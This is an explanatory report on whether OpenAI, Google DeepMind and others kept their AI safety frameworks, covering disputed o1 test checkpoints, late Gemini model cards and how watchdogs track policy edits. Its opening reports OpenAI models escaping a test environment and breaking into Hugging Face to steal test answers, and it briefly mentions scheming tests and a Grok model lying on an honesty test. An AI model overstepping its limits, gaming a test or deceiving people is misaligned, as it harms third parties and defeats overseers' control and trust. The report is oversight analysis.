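In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into another AI company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to a test. Several safety advocates told Nolan that the models appeared to have reached "critical", the highest risk level in OpenAI's framework. OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" of a model at that level until it had specified safeguards and security controls to match.

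A model reaches the critical level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws across many well-defended systems without human help. It also reaches that level if, given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out an entirely new attack strategy against a well-defended target.

Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought that on a plain reading the models had crossed the threshold, because they had worked on their own over a weekend and combined several previously unknown flaws. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, also thought the internal model seemed to meet the definition, and asked whether OpenAI disputed this. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, said that if the incident did not count as critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

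Johnston also pointed out OpenAI's best defense. The framework refers to unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and the flaws in this attack may not have included the most serious kind, such as one that gives an attacker control of a computer's operating system. That defense applies only to the first way of reaching the level. The critics have a stronger case under the second, since the models seem to have devised the break-in themselves while pursuing a broader goal. To rebut it, OpenAI would have to argue that Hugging Face was not well defended or that the strategy was not new. Both are matters of degree, and the company held most of the evidence on how the attack had worked.

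OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether it considered the models critical. A spokesperson said the company was reviewing the incident with outside advisers, overseen by its Safety and Security Committee, and would publish a technical report afterward. Investigating before assigning a rating is reasonable, but the rule exists to stop development while a model is dangerous. If the review takes months, work on the model could continue for the whole time the rule might have applied, and the public could not see whether OpenAI had paused.

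A rule that requires a halt at a threshold gives a company a strong reason to decide that its model has not reached it. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's first policy, said that the policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Gallagher reports that Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result. In 2024, Hubinger told Stein-Perlman how Anthropic interpreted its threshold, so Greenblatt could check that interpretation against the text. In July 2026, OpenAI's critics had the text of the threshold but no interpretation from the company to check.

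## Whether OpenAI tested the o1 model it released

OpenAI launched its reasoning model o1 on 5 December 2024. In the system card, the company rated it medium risk for persuasion and CBRN threats, and low risk for cybersecurity and autonomy. An OpenAI employee soon said that the tests behind those ratings had used an earlier checkpoint, which was weaker than the version customers received.

### Scores below the preview's

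The o1 model replaced o1-preview, which OpenAI had released in September. In the *OpenAI o1 System Card*, OpenAI (2024) reported that o1 did worse than o1-preview on several tests for dangerous capabilities.

| Test | o1 | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| High-school hacking challenges, twelve attempts each | 46% | 50% |
| College hacking challenges, twelve attempts each | 13% | 25% |
| Professional hacking challenges, twelve attempts each | 13% | 16% |
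| Fixing problems in real software, one attempt | 40.9% | 41.3% |
| Winning at least a bronze medal in machine-learning contests, ten attempts | 24% | 37% |

The difference between o1 and the preview in software repair was negligible, but o1 solved only about half as many of the college hacking challenges. Dylan Patel, an industry analyst, complained online that by OpenAI's benchmarks the new model was worse than the preview in many ways. He guessed that OpenAI had compressed the model too much or cut its thinking time.

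An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon replied that some of the benchmarks "were not run on the release version of o1". Roon wrote that the preparedness tests had used an earlier checkpoint that did not follow instructions as well, and that the released model was better than the preview "in every meaningful way". Roon was not sure why OpenAI hadn't communicated this better.

The exchange appears in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* (2024), a post by Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi). He argued that, apart from the reports by outside testers, OpenAI had not really published a card for o1. He said the company had taken results from a substantially weaker model, labelled them "o1", and used them as evidence that o1 was safe to release. He thought this defeated the purpose of both the card and the Preparedness Framework.

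Mowshowitz sent OpenAI a draft on the morning of 11 December and asked which results described the released o1, which described o1 pro (a version that spends more computation on each answer), and how the company would handle this in future. He had received no substantive reply by the afternoon of 13 December.

### How the card changed

Mowshowitz also asked whether OpenAI couldn't have found time to say on the card that it was out of date. OpenAI had given a partial warning on page 15 of the PDF. In a copy saved the day after the launch, it wrote that the model it tested "was a near-final, post-mitigation model", meaning one that had already had its safety training, and that the figures for the production model might vary.

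That warning was easy to miss, and it left out how the two versions differed. The omission matters most in the passage on hacking, where OpenAI explained that o1 scored lower than o1-preview largely because o1-preview was better at following instructions. OpenAI did not mention that it had since improved instruction-following in the version it was releasing.

The missing information is on the card's current web page, in a section called "Scope of testing" (OpenAI, 2024). A footnote dates the section to 19 December, two weeks after the launch. The date comes from OpenAI, but it is consistent with the PDF, which lacks the section. OpenAI used one checkpoint, "o1-near-final-checkpoint", for the preparedness evaluations and external red teaming, in which outside experts look for dangerous behavior. It used another, "o1-dec5-release", for its other safety tests, such as whether the model refuses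 harmful requests.

OpenAI argued in the same section that the earlier results still applied because the base model, the product of the main training run, had stayed the same. It described the changes between the two checkpoints as "incremental post-training improvements" to how well the model followed instructions and formats. It gave no side-by-side scores for the two checkpoints.

| Subject | PDF of 5 December 2024 | Present web page |
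|---|---|---|
| Version in the preparedness evaluations | "Near-final", without a name | o1-near-final-checkpoint |
| Version in the other safety tests | Not specified | o1-dec5-release |
| Changes between the two | Not described | Better instruction- and format-following, same base model |
| o1-preview's score on StrongReject, a test of resistance to jailbreaks | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| METR's full report on o1 | Refers readers to it | "Forthcoming" |

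The added section shows that Mowshowitz's main claim was too broad, although nobody outside OpenAI could have known this on 13 December. OpenAI had run its tests of refusals, jailbreaks, false statements and bias on the version it released, so many of the internal results he had dismissed did describe that model. He had made an exception for the outside testers' reports and presumed that METR tested the final o1. But those reports were about earlier versions, and the PDF already stated that METR had an earlier checkpoint.

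The StrongReject score shows how confusing this was. The test measures how well a model resists the most effective jailbreaks, and higher scores are better. In the PDF, o1 scored 0.72 and the preview scored 0.84. Mowshowitz attributed the decline to the old checkpoint and hoped that the real o1 had reversed it, but OpenAI says it ran this test on the release version. OpenAI has since changed the preview's score to 0.66, so o1 now shows an improvement. That may be a legitimate correction, but none of the page's footnotes explains it, and someone who reads only the current page won't know that the card once showed a decline.

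The web page's heading still gives 5 December as the date of the last update, but the reference list includes a paper that OpenAI accessed on 21 December, so the heading doesn't help date these edits.

### Whether OpenAI owed another round of tests

In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI (2023) promised to run the same evaluations on a worst-case version of a model and on a version with safeguards in place. It did not promise that the safeguarded version would be the exact one it released, so testing a near-final checkpoint did not by itself break that promise.

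The 5 December version had no score of its own. Under the release rule, OpenAI could release it only if the near-final checkpoint's score of medium also applied to it, which depended on how much the model had changed since that checkpoint.

OpenAI had also promised to test often enough to catch any "non-trivial capability change", and gave a doubling of effective compute and a major algorithmic breakthrough as examples. Some extra training on the same base model probably involved neither. But a smaller change could still be non-trivial, and OpenAI had not defined "non-trivial".

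OpenAI's official account is hard to reconcile with that of its employee Roon. If the released model was better than the preview in every meaningful way, including on college hacking challenges, its score on those challenges must have risen from 13 percent to more than 25, which would not be a trivial change. But Roon may not have meant the claim so literally. The posts were informal and seem to draw on everyday use of the model for programming, so they don't show that anyone had repeated the hacking tests.

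OpenAI could have settled the matter by rerunning the automated tests on the release version and publishing both sets of scores. It wrote in the card, as it had for GPT-4o, that its evaluations included "a final sweep before model launch". That sweep may well have come before the launch, but the published preparedness results are not from the release version.

Another round of tests was probably due. OpenAI had found that poor instruction-following was holding down the hacking scores, and it then improved instruction-following. Because it had promised to catch any non-trivial change, it had a specific reason to check whether the scores had changed. They might have changed very little, so this does not prove that more tests were due.

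It is much less likely that OpenAI broke the release rule. It would have done so only if the released o1 deserved a rating of high in at least one category. Cybersecurity and autonomy were rated two levels below high. CBRN and persuasion were only one level below, but late changes to formatting and instruction-following probably mattered less there, because people judged many of the tests and could make sense of an untidy answer that a program expecting a command in a certain form would record as a failure.

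The CBRN results were also some way below a high rating. Biosecurity and chemistry experts from Signature Science, a company that works on national security, tested a version of o1 without safeguards on 34 scenarios for designing new weapons. Of these, 22 were rated medium and 12 low. In persuasion tests, graders preferred o1's arguments to a randomly chosen human reply about 80 to 90 percent of the time, but OpenAI saw no sign that the model outperformed the best human writers.

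Mowshowitz would have been surprised if o1 had turned out to be high risk in any category. He thought it might deserve a medium rating in more categories, which would still have allowed OpenAI to release it. He was more worried that the same mistakes could one day lead a company to rate a high-risk model as medium.

### Why a weaker checkpoint is worse for safety tests

Someone asked Roon why OpenAI didn't test the current version and revise the card. Roon answered that progress was so fast that the company had to write many cards, and that preparedness evaluations were meant to certify that a model was not dangerous, rather than to show off its abilities. That fairly describes their purpose, but it makes the use of a weaker checkpoint harder to defend.

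If a company tests an early version of a model and the final version is better, the results understate what the final version can do. Customers are no worse off if an advertisement says the model can repair 41 percent of software problems and it can actually repair more. But if the company wants to show that the model can't carry out a serious cyberattack, the early version's failures don't support that conclusion, because the final version might succeed.

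Small changes in formatting can have large effects on a score. For example, a model might be able to solve a certain challenge on 6 percent of its attempts but spoil half of them by writing commands in the wrong form. It would then succeed on 3 percent of attempts and have about a 31 percent chance of solving the challenge at least once in twelve attempts (1 − 0.97¹²). If minor further training of the same base model removed the formatting errors, that chance would rise to about 52 percent (1 − 0.94¹²).

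OpenAI acknowledged part of this problem in the card, calling its preparedness results a lower bound on the risks. Mowshowitz replied that anyone deciding whether a model is safe needs an upper bound.

No test can establish a strict upper limit on a model's capabilities, but testers can get closer by giving themselves an advantage over the people who will use the model. OpenAI did this for some of its CBRN tests by using a version without safeguards. Testing an older checkpoint has the opposite effect, because the testers then have a less capable model than customers do.

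The same concern applies to o1 pro, which is not on OpenAI's list of evaluated checkpoints. OpenAI wrote that the evaluations "pertain to the full family of o1 models", and may have meant this to include o1 pro. Some of the tests give an idea of what extra computation can achieve, because the hacking tests allowed twelve attempts and several of the biology tests used the most common of 32 answers. But these methods are at best a substitute for testing o1 pro itself, and OpenAI did not publish separate ratings for it.

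On 17 December, twelve days after launching o1, OpenAI released an improved version to customers. OpenAI stated in another footnote that the card did not cover this version or any later update. Its promise in the framework to catch non-trivial changes also applied to updates, but OpenAI didn't state in the card whether it had checked this one.

### Which versions the outside testers had

The US and UK governments' AI Safety Institutes also tested o1 before its release. In their joint technical report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024), they described an early version that lacked the public version's full safeguards and had trouble using tools and formatting its output. They also called it "a version of o1 released on Dec 5, 2024". They may have meant only that o1 came out on that date, because their other description rules out the finished model.

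The institutes worked around the formatting trouble by adjusting their prompts and adding simple ways for the model to recover from errors. The US institute then gave o1 40 public hacking challenges, with ten attempts at each. o1 solved 18 of them (45 percent), while the best of the comparison models, which included o1-preview, solved 14 (35 percent). According to the institutes' summary, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, o1 solved every challenge that any comparison model solved, plus three cryptography challenges that none of them did.

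This is the reverse of OpenAI's result, in which o1 trailed the preview at hacking. The challenges were different, and a lead of four could be partly luck. But the result would make sense if the early version's main weakness was its formatting and the institutes had partly compensated for it. It suggests that OpenAI's scores understated even what the early version could do.

The UK institute's results were less favorable to o1. On software engineering tasks, o1 succeeded 50 percent of the time, against 67 percent for the best comparison model. On hacking challenges at the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice," it solved 46 percent according to the technical report, the same as the best comparison model, but 36 percent according to the summary. The institutes updated the summary in February 2025, so one figure may be a correction of the other.

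US AISI and UK AISI gave OpenAI their initial findings before the release and published them on 18 December, the day before OpenAI added its section on checkpoints. The two institutes had limited time to test the model, as OpenAI's own testers had with GPT-4o. They warned that a version better suited to using tools might do better on many of the tests, and they made no claims about any other version of o1.

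METR had similar difficulties with its earlier checkpoint. With a basic setup, o1 seemed to do worse than a model already on the market. After METR adapted the software around the model, partly by having the model choose among six options at each step, o1 did as well as people given two hours per task. METR estimated that about 70 percent of the remaining failures were still probably spurious, such as using tools incorrectly. OpenAI had not told METR which tool formats it had trained the model on.

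With earlier models, roughly half of spurious failures took little effort to fix. If the same was true of o1, a modest amount of work would have removed about a third of all its failures (0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35). A large share of spurious failures doesn't mean that the model was about to improve dramatically, but removing a third of its failures could change a reader's view of it, even without counting any gains from the later training.

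Readers also had to wait for the details. METR's *Evaluation reports* dates the o1 report to 31 January 2025, 57 days after the launch.

It is even less clear which version Apollo Research tested for scheming against its developers. In the card's appendix, OpenAI calls the model in Apollo's examples "o1-redteam", a name that does not appear in its list of two checkpoints. The name could refer to the near-final checkpoint or to a separate version. OpenAI also wrote that red teamers had used "various snapshots of the model" between October and early December, which doesn't fit well with its later statement that external red teamers tested the near-final checkpoint.

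### The o3-mini card

On the day METR published its o1 report, OpenAI released o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model, with a card that was much clearer about which version each evaluation used. OpenAI (2025) listed "o3-mini-near-final-checkpoint" and "o3-mini (the launched checkpoint)". The red teaming and two persuasion studies with human participants used the near-final checkpoint, and all the other evaluations used the launched one.

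That division of work is sensible because a company can repeat automated tests on the final version fairly quickly, while recruiting people for a new persuasion study would take longer. It also weakens the excuse that OpenAI was moving too fast to test what it released, since less than two months after o1, it ran most of its tests on the version it released.

The final version of o3-mini was the first OpenAI model to reach medium risk for autonomy, which the company attributed to better coding and research engineering. This suggests that OpenAI's models that winter were close enough to the boundary between low and medium that a few points lost to bad formatting could have affected a rating. It doesn't show that o1 deserved a medium rating, because o1 is a different model.

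For persuasion, OpenAI still relied on its own judgement. It called the late changes to o3-mini small and incremental and said the risk recommendations based on the earlier checkpoint remained valid, but it gave no figures in that passage to support this. Persuasion was one of the categories in which o3-mini was already at the limit for release.

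## Google DeepMind's framework before its start date

Google DeepMind made very few specific promises in its first framework, unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, whose promises critics could try to hold them to. When Google DeepMind published the framework on 17 May 2024, it wrote that it aimed "to have this initial framework implemented by early 2025". If an outsider had found during 2024 that the company was doing little of what the framework described, the finding would have embarrassed the company but not proved a breach.

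### Aims and existing duties

Most of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* is about things the company planned to do or had yet to write.

| Subject | Wording in May 2024 | What it amounted to |
|---|---|---|
| Testing in general | Frontier models "are tested periodically" | Current practice, with no interval |
| How often | "We are aiming to evaluate our models" at each sixfold rise in effective compute and after each three months' worth of fine-tuning progress | An aim |
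| Warning signs | "we will define a set of evaluations" | Tests and pass marks still to be written |
| Safeguards for each capability level | "we will develop mitigation plans" | Still to be written |
| Alerting outside bodies | "We are exploring internal policies" | Under consideration |

The company described only one item in the table, periodic testing, as already happening, and testing once a year would have fit that description. The sixfold interval would have been hard to check even if it had been a firm rule. Google roughly estimated in a footnote that a sixfold rise in effective compute corresponds to a model 2 to 2.5 times larger, but it doesn't publish the sizes of its largest models.

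Press coverage made DeepMind's plans sound firmer than they were. In *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models*, Albergotti (2024) wrote that the company's models "will be reevaluated" every time the computing power used in training rises sixfold. DeepMind had not promised this, so someone who had read only that article could have wrongly accused it of missing a test.

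Google replaced version 1.0 on 4 February 2025, at about the time it had hoped to finish implementing it, so the first version may never have been fully in force. In *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025), Google said it intended to evaluate its most powerful models "regularly", which is looser than its earlier aim of evaluating models at every sixfold increase in effective compute.

### DeepMind's replies to its critics

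Stein-Perlman called the framework weak and unambitious. The testing plans seemed reasonable to Stein-Perlman, but the document contained no commitments and described safeguards too vaguely for DeepMind to commit to them. Stein-Perlman wanted companies to make firm commitments and also describe their other plans, clearly separated from the commitments. Stein-Perlman had heard that the safety team had better and more detailed plans, and suggested that DeepMind might have rushed the document out before the AI summit in Seoul the following week.

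A senior DeepMind staff member replied that the company preferred to try the framework out and fix any problems first, since the science was at an early stage. The staff member added that DeepMind was running evaluations anyway, and that its leaders thought carefully about which commitments to make because they took them seriously. That is a respectable reason for caution, given that Anthropic had committed to testing every three months, missed the deadline once and then dropped the rule. But DeepMind's caution also meant that readers had to take the company's word for what it was doing during the trial period.

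The staff member also explained that "three months of fine-tuning progress" was meant to include improvements made after a model's release. The document described security measures Google hoped to add but left out some others, such as a program against insider threats, because Google already had them.

The most important ambiguity was whether "deployment" included use inside the company, since a developer may give a model wide access to its own systems long before any customer can use it. Two weeks before publication, Stein-Perlman had advised a senior DeepMind employee to clarify this, putting it first on a list of ambiguities to avoid. The staff member answered that "deployment" meant external deployment unless the text said otherwise, because most AI researchers use the word that way.

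Under that definition, Google could use a model with critical capabilities internally without the deployment safeguards required for outside users. One of the higher safeguard levels included some protection against improper internal access. Stein-Perlman pointed out that this protection addressed people misusing the model, and was more worried that a model might scheme against its developers or escape while they were using it. The staff member agreed that the framework didn't cover those risks yet, and said DeepMind had started with deliberate misuse because it seemed likely to appear first.

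These answers were helpful, but they were forum comments and did not amend the policy. Anyone checking DeepMind's conduct against version 1.0 would have needed to find them to know what "deployment" meant.

### The evaluations DeepMind published

DeepMind disclosed more about its test results than about its obligations. In March 2024, two months before the framework, its safety team published a paper on dangerous-capability evaluations of Gemini 1.0. The company's technical report on the model, *Gemini* (2023), also briefly described such tests. The models solved entry-level hacking challenges but struggled with those that required longer exploration and planning. Agents built on them were not close to succeeding at most of the tasks involved in acquiring resources and improving themselves. Without hints, they generally failed to notice opportunities to modify the computer systems around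 them. DeepMind also tested whether the models could persuade or deceive people in one-to-one conversations.

According to Dragan and colleagues, the March paper describes ways to measure how close a model is to succeeding at a task it still fails, and includes expert forecasts. These measurements are useful for early warning because one model that scores zero may be much closer to succeeding than another with the same score.

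In a comparison later in 2024, Stein-Perlman rated DeepMind above OpenAI and Anthropic for the range of dangers it tested and for sharing its methods and results, but last of the three for giving outside evaluators access before release. DeepMind scored most of its evaluations on a scale from 0 to 4 but had not decided in advance which score would require action. The tests also did not match the framework's thresholds. For example, DeepMind had tested persuasion, but the framework had no threshold for it.

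DeepMind published results for Gemini 1.0 and 1.5, but its framework did not promise to publish any for later models. Such a promise tells readers what to expect, so they notice if results are missing. OpenAI, for example, had promised a scorecard, so critics could complain when GPT-4o came out without one.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and its late card

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental free for anyone to use on 25 March 2025. It published no safety testing information that day, according to a timeline in *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a briefing by the activist group PauseAI. According to the same timeline, Google's head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch on 3 April that the model had no model card because the company considered it an "experimental" release.

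A Google spokesperson gave Fortune a different answer on 2 April, saying that the company had tested the model before releasing it and that model cards were "forthcoming" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). No card had appeared when the article came out a week later.

The card came out on 16 April, 22 days after the release, together with a version called Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview. PauseAI describes this as essentially the same model. If that is right, Google published the card when it changed little more than the model's label. The card was six pages long, and an AI governance expert called it "meager", Fortune reported. Google said it was "inaccurate" to suggest that it had reneged on its commitments. On 28 April it added a mention of "third party external testers" without naming them. By July the card had grown to 17 pages, about half of them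 on frontier risks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025).

Google seems to have applied the exception for experimental models more than once. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* web page has no card for Gemini 2.0 Pro because, according to a footnote, the company released that model only as an experimental one. This suggests that Google didn't invent this explanation just for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the exception can cover almost any model, because the company chooses the label. Calling a free public model experimental also doesn't prevent people from misusing it.

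Readers had good reason to want the results early. Google reported in the technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) that Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached any critical level, but was significantly better at helping with cyberattacks than earlier Gemini models. "Following our Frontier Safety Framework", the company was preparing a response plan that included more frequent testing and faster work on safeguards. This statement is also public evidence that Google was by then carrying out at least part of the framework.

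### Which promise the critics meant

The dispute resumed on 29 August 2025, when PauseAI published an open letter in which 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of violating its safety commitments (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). The signatories included Des Browne, a former defence secretary. Like the journalists in April, they based their complaint on pledges Google had made to governments. Nobody in this dispute relied on the company's own framework.

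| Pledge | Critics who cited it | What Google had agreed to do |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Nolan and Kahn | Publish reports on major public releases more powerful than the current state of the art, including safety evaluations |
| G7 code of conduct, October 2023 | Nolan and Kahn | Report publicly on its systems' capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024: assessment | PauseAI | Assess a model's risks before deploying it |
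| Seoul commitments: transparency | Nolan and Kahn; the parliamentarians | Be open about how it carries out its safety evaluations, except where this would create disproportionate risk or reveal sensitive commercial information |
| Seoul commitments: outside involvement | Nolan and Kahn; PauseAI; the parliamentarians | Explain how, if at all, governments and other outsiders help to assess its models |

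Google could hardly claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro was too weak to fall under the White House pledge, since it was advertising the model as its most capable and as the leader on common benchmarks. The pledge applied to public releases and made no exception for experimental ones. Google therefore broke the pledge as most readers would understand it, but because the pledge set no deadline, Google did not clearly break its wording.

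PauseAI's charge about risk assessment is weak. Google had agreed to assess the model before deploying it, and a late report doesn't prove that the assessment was late. The company said it had tested the model before release, and PauseAI claimed only that Google had violated the "spirit" of this commitment.

The charge about outside involvement was stronger. Nolan and Kahn had asked whether the British or American government institutes had evaluated the model, and Google did not answer. A yes or no would hardly have revealed a commercial secret. Google could have argued that the commitment required only a general account of its practices, not a statement about each model, but it does not seem to have made that argument in its replies to Fortune. Google answered the question in August, almost five months after Fortune had asked, when a spokesperson told TIME that the company was "fulfilling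 our public commitments" and that the UK AI Security Institute and other outside testers checked its models, including Gemini 2.5.

Some people thought Google was the wrong target for the letter. One participant in an online discussion argued that Google was at worst the third-best AI company at publishing evaluation results, and that Meta and xAI were far worse. That may be true, but it doesn't affect whether Google kept its pledges. British politicians also had a practical reason to write to Google DeepMind, since it is the only leading AI developer headquartered in the UK.

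In the letter, UK lawmakers asked the company to clarify its commitments on deployment and government testing, and to publish a specific timeline for its safety reports, according to MLex's *Google DeepMind accused of breaking AI safety commitments by UK lawmakers* (2025). Outsiders could have used a published timeline to check whether later reports were on time.

### What Google now commits to on timing

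Google's current framework, *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), sets a deadline for testing but none for publishing the results. Google assesses a new frontier model against the framework's capability levels before the first external deployment. It may skip this for a small private release, such as one to a few trusted testers, if its internal reviewers accept the risk. A later version needs another full assessment only if it is materially more capable and Google believes the gain could undermine its case that the risk is acceptable.

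Google has also settled the earlier argument about what "deployment" means. A glossary defines external deployment as release to anyone outside Google and internal deployment as release to employees. It has a separate category for high-risk internal uses, such as automating AI research. Safeguards against some dangers now apply to those uses too. This change began with the September 2025 revision, which Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) describe in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*.

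Under the framework, Google reviews its adherence at least once a year and sends the review to its own governance bodies, with no promise to publish it. If a model reaches a critical level and poses a serious risk that Google has not dealt with, the company aims to inform the relevant government authorities. On its website, Google DeepMind directs readers to safety reports for full results and to model cards for summaries, without committing to publish either by a particular date.

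In its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (May 2025), Google promised one detailed technical report per model family and said the next would come after the 2.5 series became generally available. Fortune reported that Kevin Bankston, an adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, worried that Google might stop publishing separate results for fine-tuned versions, which can behave very differently from the original. In a later case that is easier to defend, Google relied on its tests of Gemini 3 Pro in the *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card*, on the grounds that Flash was less capable and Pro had not reached any critical level.

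If the current framework had applied to Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google would have had to finish its assessment before 25 March 2025, because a free release to everyone does not count as a small private release. Google could still have published the model card 22 days later.

Google has recently done better than its rules require. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) dates both the card and the model to November 2025, and Google published a separate report on the framework's tests that month. According to Mills's *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (2026), Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to a small group of cybersecurity partners in September 2026. The card followed 13 days later, on 13 October. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published the same month, is more than 90 pages long and has sections on independent external testing, which the first Gemini 2.5 Pro card did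 not mention.

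## How watchdogs track changes in company documents

Companies often revise their frameworks and system cards, and they usually leave only the latest version on their websites. To check what a company had promised or disclosed on an earlier date, outsiders need a saved copy. A few outside groups keep these copies, along with registers of each company's promises. They use them for document forensics, which means working out what a company published, when, and how the documents changed.

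### From a promise to a published finding

A watchdog first copies each promise word for word and notes its date and document version. A paraphrase can make an aim sound like a duty, as press coverage of Google DeepMind's first framework did. The watchdog then saves the page regularly, since nobody knows in advance which sentence the company will change. When a new copy differs from the last, someone compares them line by line to see whether the change affects a promise.

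The watchdog also compares the promises with what the company discloses later, such as a system card or a test score. If something seems to be missing, it asks the company before publishing. Afterwards it corrects any mistakes that the company or readers point out.

The Midas Project went through most of these steps with Google in February 2026. At the time, Google's framework called for evaluations whenever an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 for hard problems. The new version scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a set of reasoning puzzles on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 percent.

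According to Gallagher, the group asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When the group followed up, Google said it had also run further safety evaluations, and that these supported the launch. Gemini 3.1 Pro came out a week after the Deep Think update, and Google published a separate model card for it. The Midas Project took this as a sign that Deep Think had been running on an unannounced new model all week.

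The follow-up question was worth asking because Google's answer weakened the charge. Gallagher quotes a promise to evaluate, and Google said it had done so. The remaining complaint is that readers couldn't see the results. The inference about a hidden model is plausible, but it rests mainly on timing, and only Google could confirm it. Anyone judging the case also needs the framework in force in February, since Google replaced it in April.

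### What each tool can prove

A web archive such as the Wayback Machine visits a page and stores what the server sends, along with the time of the visit. Neither the company nor its critics run the archive, so both have reason to trust the copy. But each copy, including those of OpenAI's GPT-4o page, is evidence only of what the page contained at the moment of the visit.

A redline is a copy of a document with the deletions and additions marked. A typical program makes one by finding the longest sequence of lines that appears in the same order in both versions, then marking everything else as deleted or added. If a company moves a paragraph from the main text to an appendix, this method shows a deletion and an addition. It also marks every change the same way, so a reader has to notice that replacing "will" with "aims to" matters more than a page of new formatting.

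Companies also make redlines and change logs. In October 2024, Anthropic promised to update the public version of its policy before any changes took effect and to record the differences in a log. Stein-Perlman quoted this promise in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*. Such logs save time, but the company chooses what to include. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, Mowshowitz warned readers in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* not to use the framework's Appendix A as a change log because it was incomplete. A watchdog that has saved both versions can make its own redline and see what the company left out.

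File metadata is weaker evidence. A PDF usually includes its creation and last-modified dates, but these come from the computer used, and anyone can edit them. They may suggest that a draft existed by a certain day, but they don't show when the company put it online.

Timestamps can mislead even when no one intends them to. In May 2025, Obsolete noticed that a TIME article about Claude Opus 4 was timestamped 6:45 a.m. Pacific time, although TIME had taken the article down and did not restore it until 9:45. Obsolete suspected a time-zone mistake, which is likely because Pacific and Eastern time are three hours apart.

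A cryptographic hash is a fingerprint that a program computes from a file. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any length into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing a single comma in the file gives a completely different hash. There are about 10⁷⁷ possible hashes, and nobody has published a practical way to make a second file that matches a given one.

If a watchdog publishes the hash of a saved page in June and produces a file with the same hash in December, readers can be confident that the file has not changed since June. The hash doesn't show who wrote the file, because anyone could write a fake policy and compute a valid hash for it. Proving authorship would require a digital signature made with a key known to belong to the company. The hash doesn't contain a date either, so the date has to come from an independent party who recorded the hash at the time.

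### Dating an unannounced edit

Suppose Northlight, the invented developer from earlier, promises to test every model "before external release". On 24 June it gives an untested model to thirty business customers. It then tests the model and opens it to everyone on 10 July. A watchdog saves a copy of Northlight's framework page every two weeks.

| Date of the watchdog's copy | When Northlight promises to test |
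|---|---|
| 3 June | "before external release" |
| 17 June | "before external release" |
| 1 July | "before general availability" |

If Northlight edited the policy only once, it did so between 17 June and 1 July. If the edit came before the release on 24 June, the release complied with the policy in force; otherwise, Northlight broke its promise and then rewrote it. The release date is the midpoint of that window, so without more evidence the two possibilities are about equally likely.

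The watchdog then finds that a public archive saved the page with the old wording on 26 June. The edit must have come later, so the case for a breach is now strong. The PDF of the new version has a creation date of 22 June, but this doesn't help Northlight much, because a file can be created days before it goes online. If the date is accurate, it suggests that staff were already preparing the change when they released the model.

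Northlight could still say that the archive had received an outdated copy from a cache, a server that stores pages to deliver them faster. So the watchdog should look for other copies from those days and ask Northlight when it posted the edit. Saving the page twice a day would have narrowed the window to about twelve hours.

ConductAtlas (2026), a commercial service that tracks companies' terms and policies, saved OpenAI's Safety Standards page at 06:15 UTC on 12 May and again at 00:02 UTC on 24 May. The second copy lacked three sentences about safety testing and real-world feedback. ConductAtlas published a hash for each copy, but it dated the update to 24 May in its summary. The copies show only that OpenAI made the edit between those two times, so the 24 May date is right only if the edit came in the first two minutes of that day.

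### AI Lab Watch and the Watchtower

A basic register of promises doesn't take long to make. For *Lab Statements on AI Governance*, Wei, Moulange and colleagues spent nine person-hours collecting the public positions of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on proposals such as independent evaluations. Keeping a register up to date is harder because someone has to continue reading the companies' documents.

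On 29 May 2024, Stein-Perlman's website AI Lab Watch added a page listing companies' commitments. AI Lab Watch asked readers to report any that were missing and said it intended to keep the page up to date. It also urged companies to announce the good things they were doing and show that they were doing them, partly because other companies might follow. A list like this makes it easier to notice when a promised document hasn't appeared, as Stein-Perlman did with OpenAI's scorecard and Anthropic's security measures.

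Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining the site in September 2025 and posted a notice saying so, but left open the possibility of returning or handing it to someone else. The register remains useful for research on 2024, but readers need to check whether an entry is still in force.

The Midas Project, which Tyler Johnston founded in early 2024, runs the Watchtower, an online dashboard of changes to AI companies' safety policies and alleged violations of them. The group made a separate register of the promises that sixteen companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The Midas Project (2025) announced in February that most of the sixteen, including Meta, Mistral AI and xAI, had fallen short of their promises.

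One of the Watchtower's clearest entries is about xAI's first framework. xAI published a draft in February 2025 that consisted largely of placeholders, then a fuller version in August, six months after the Seoul deadline. Gallagher reports that the August version barred xAI from deploying a model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9 percent of the time on the test.

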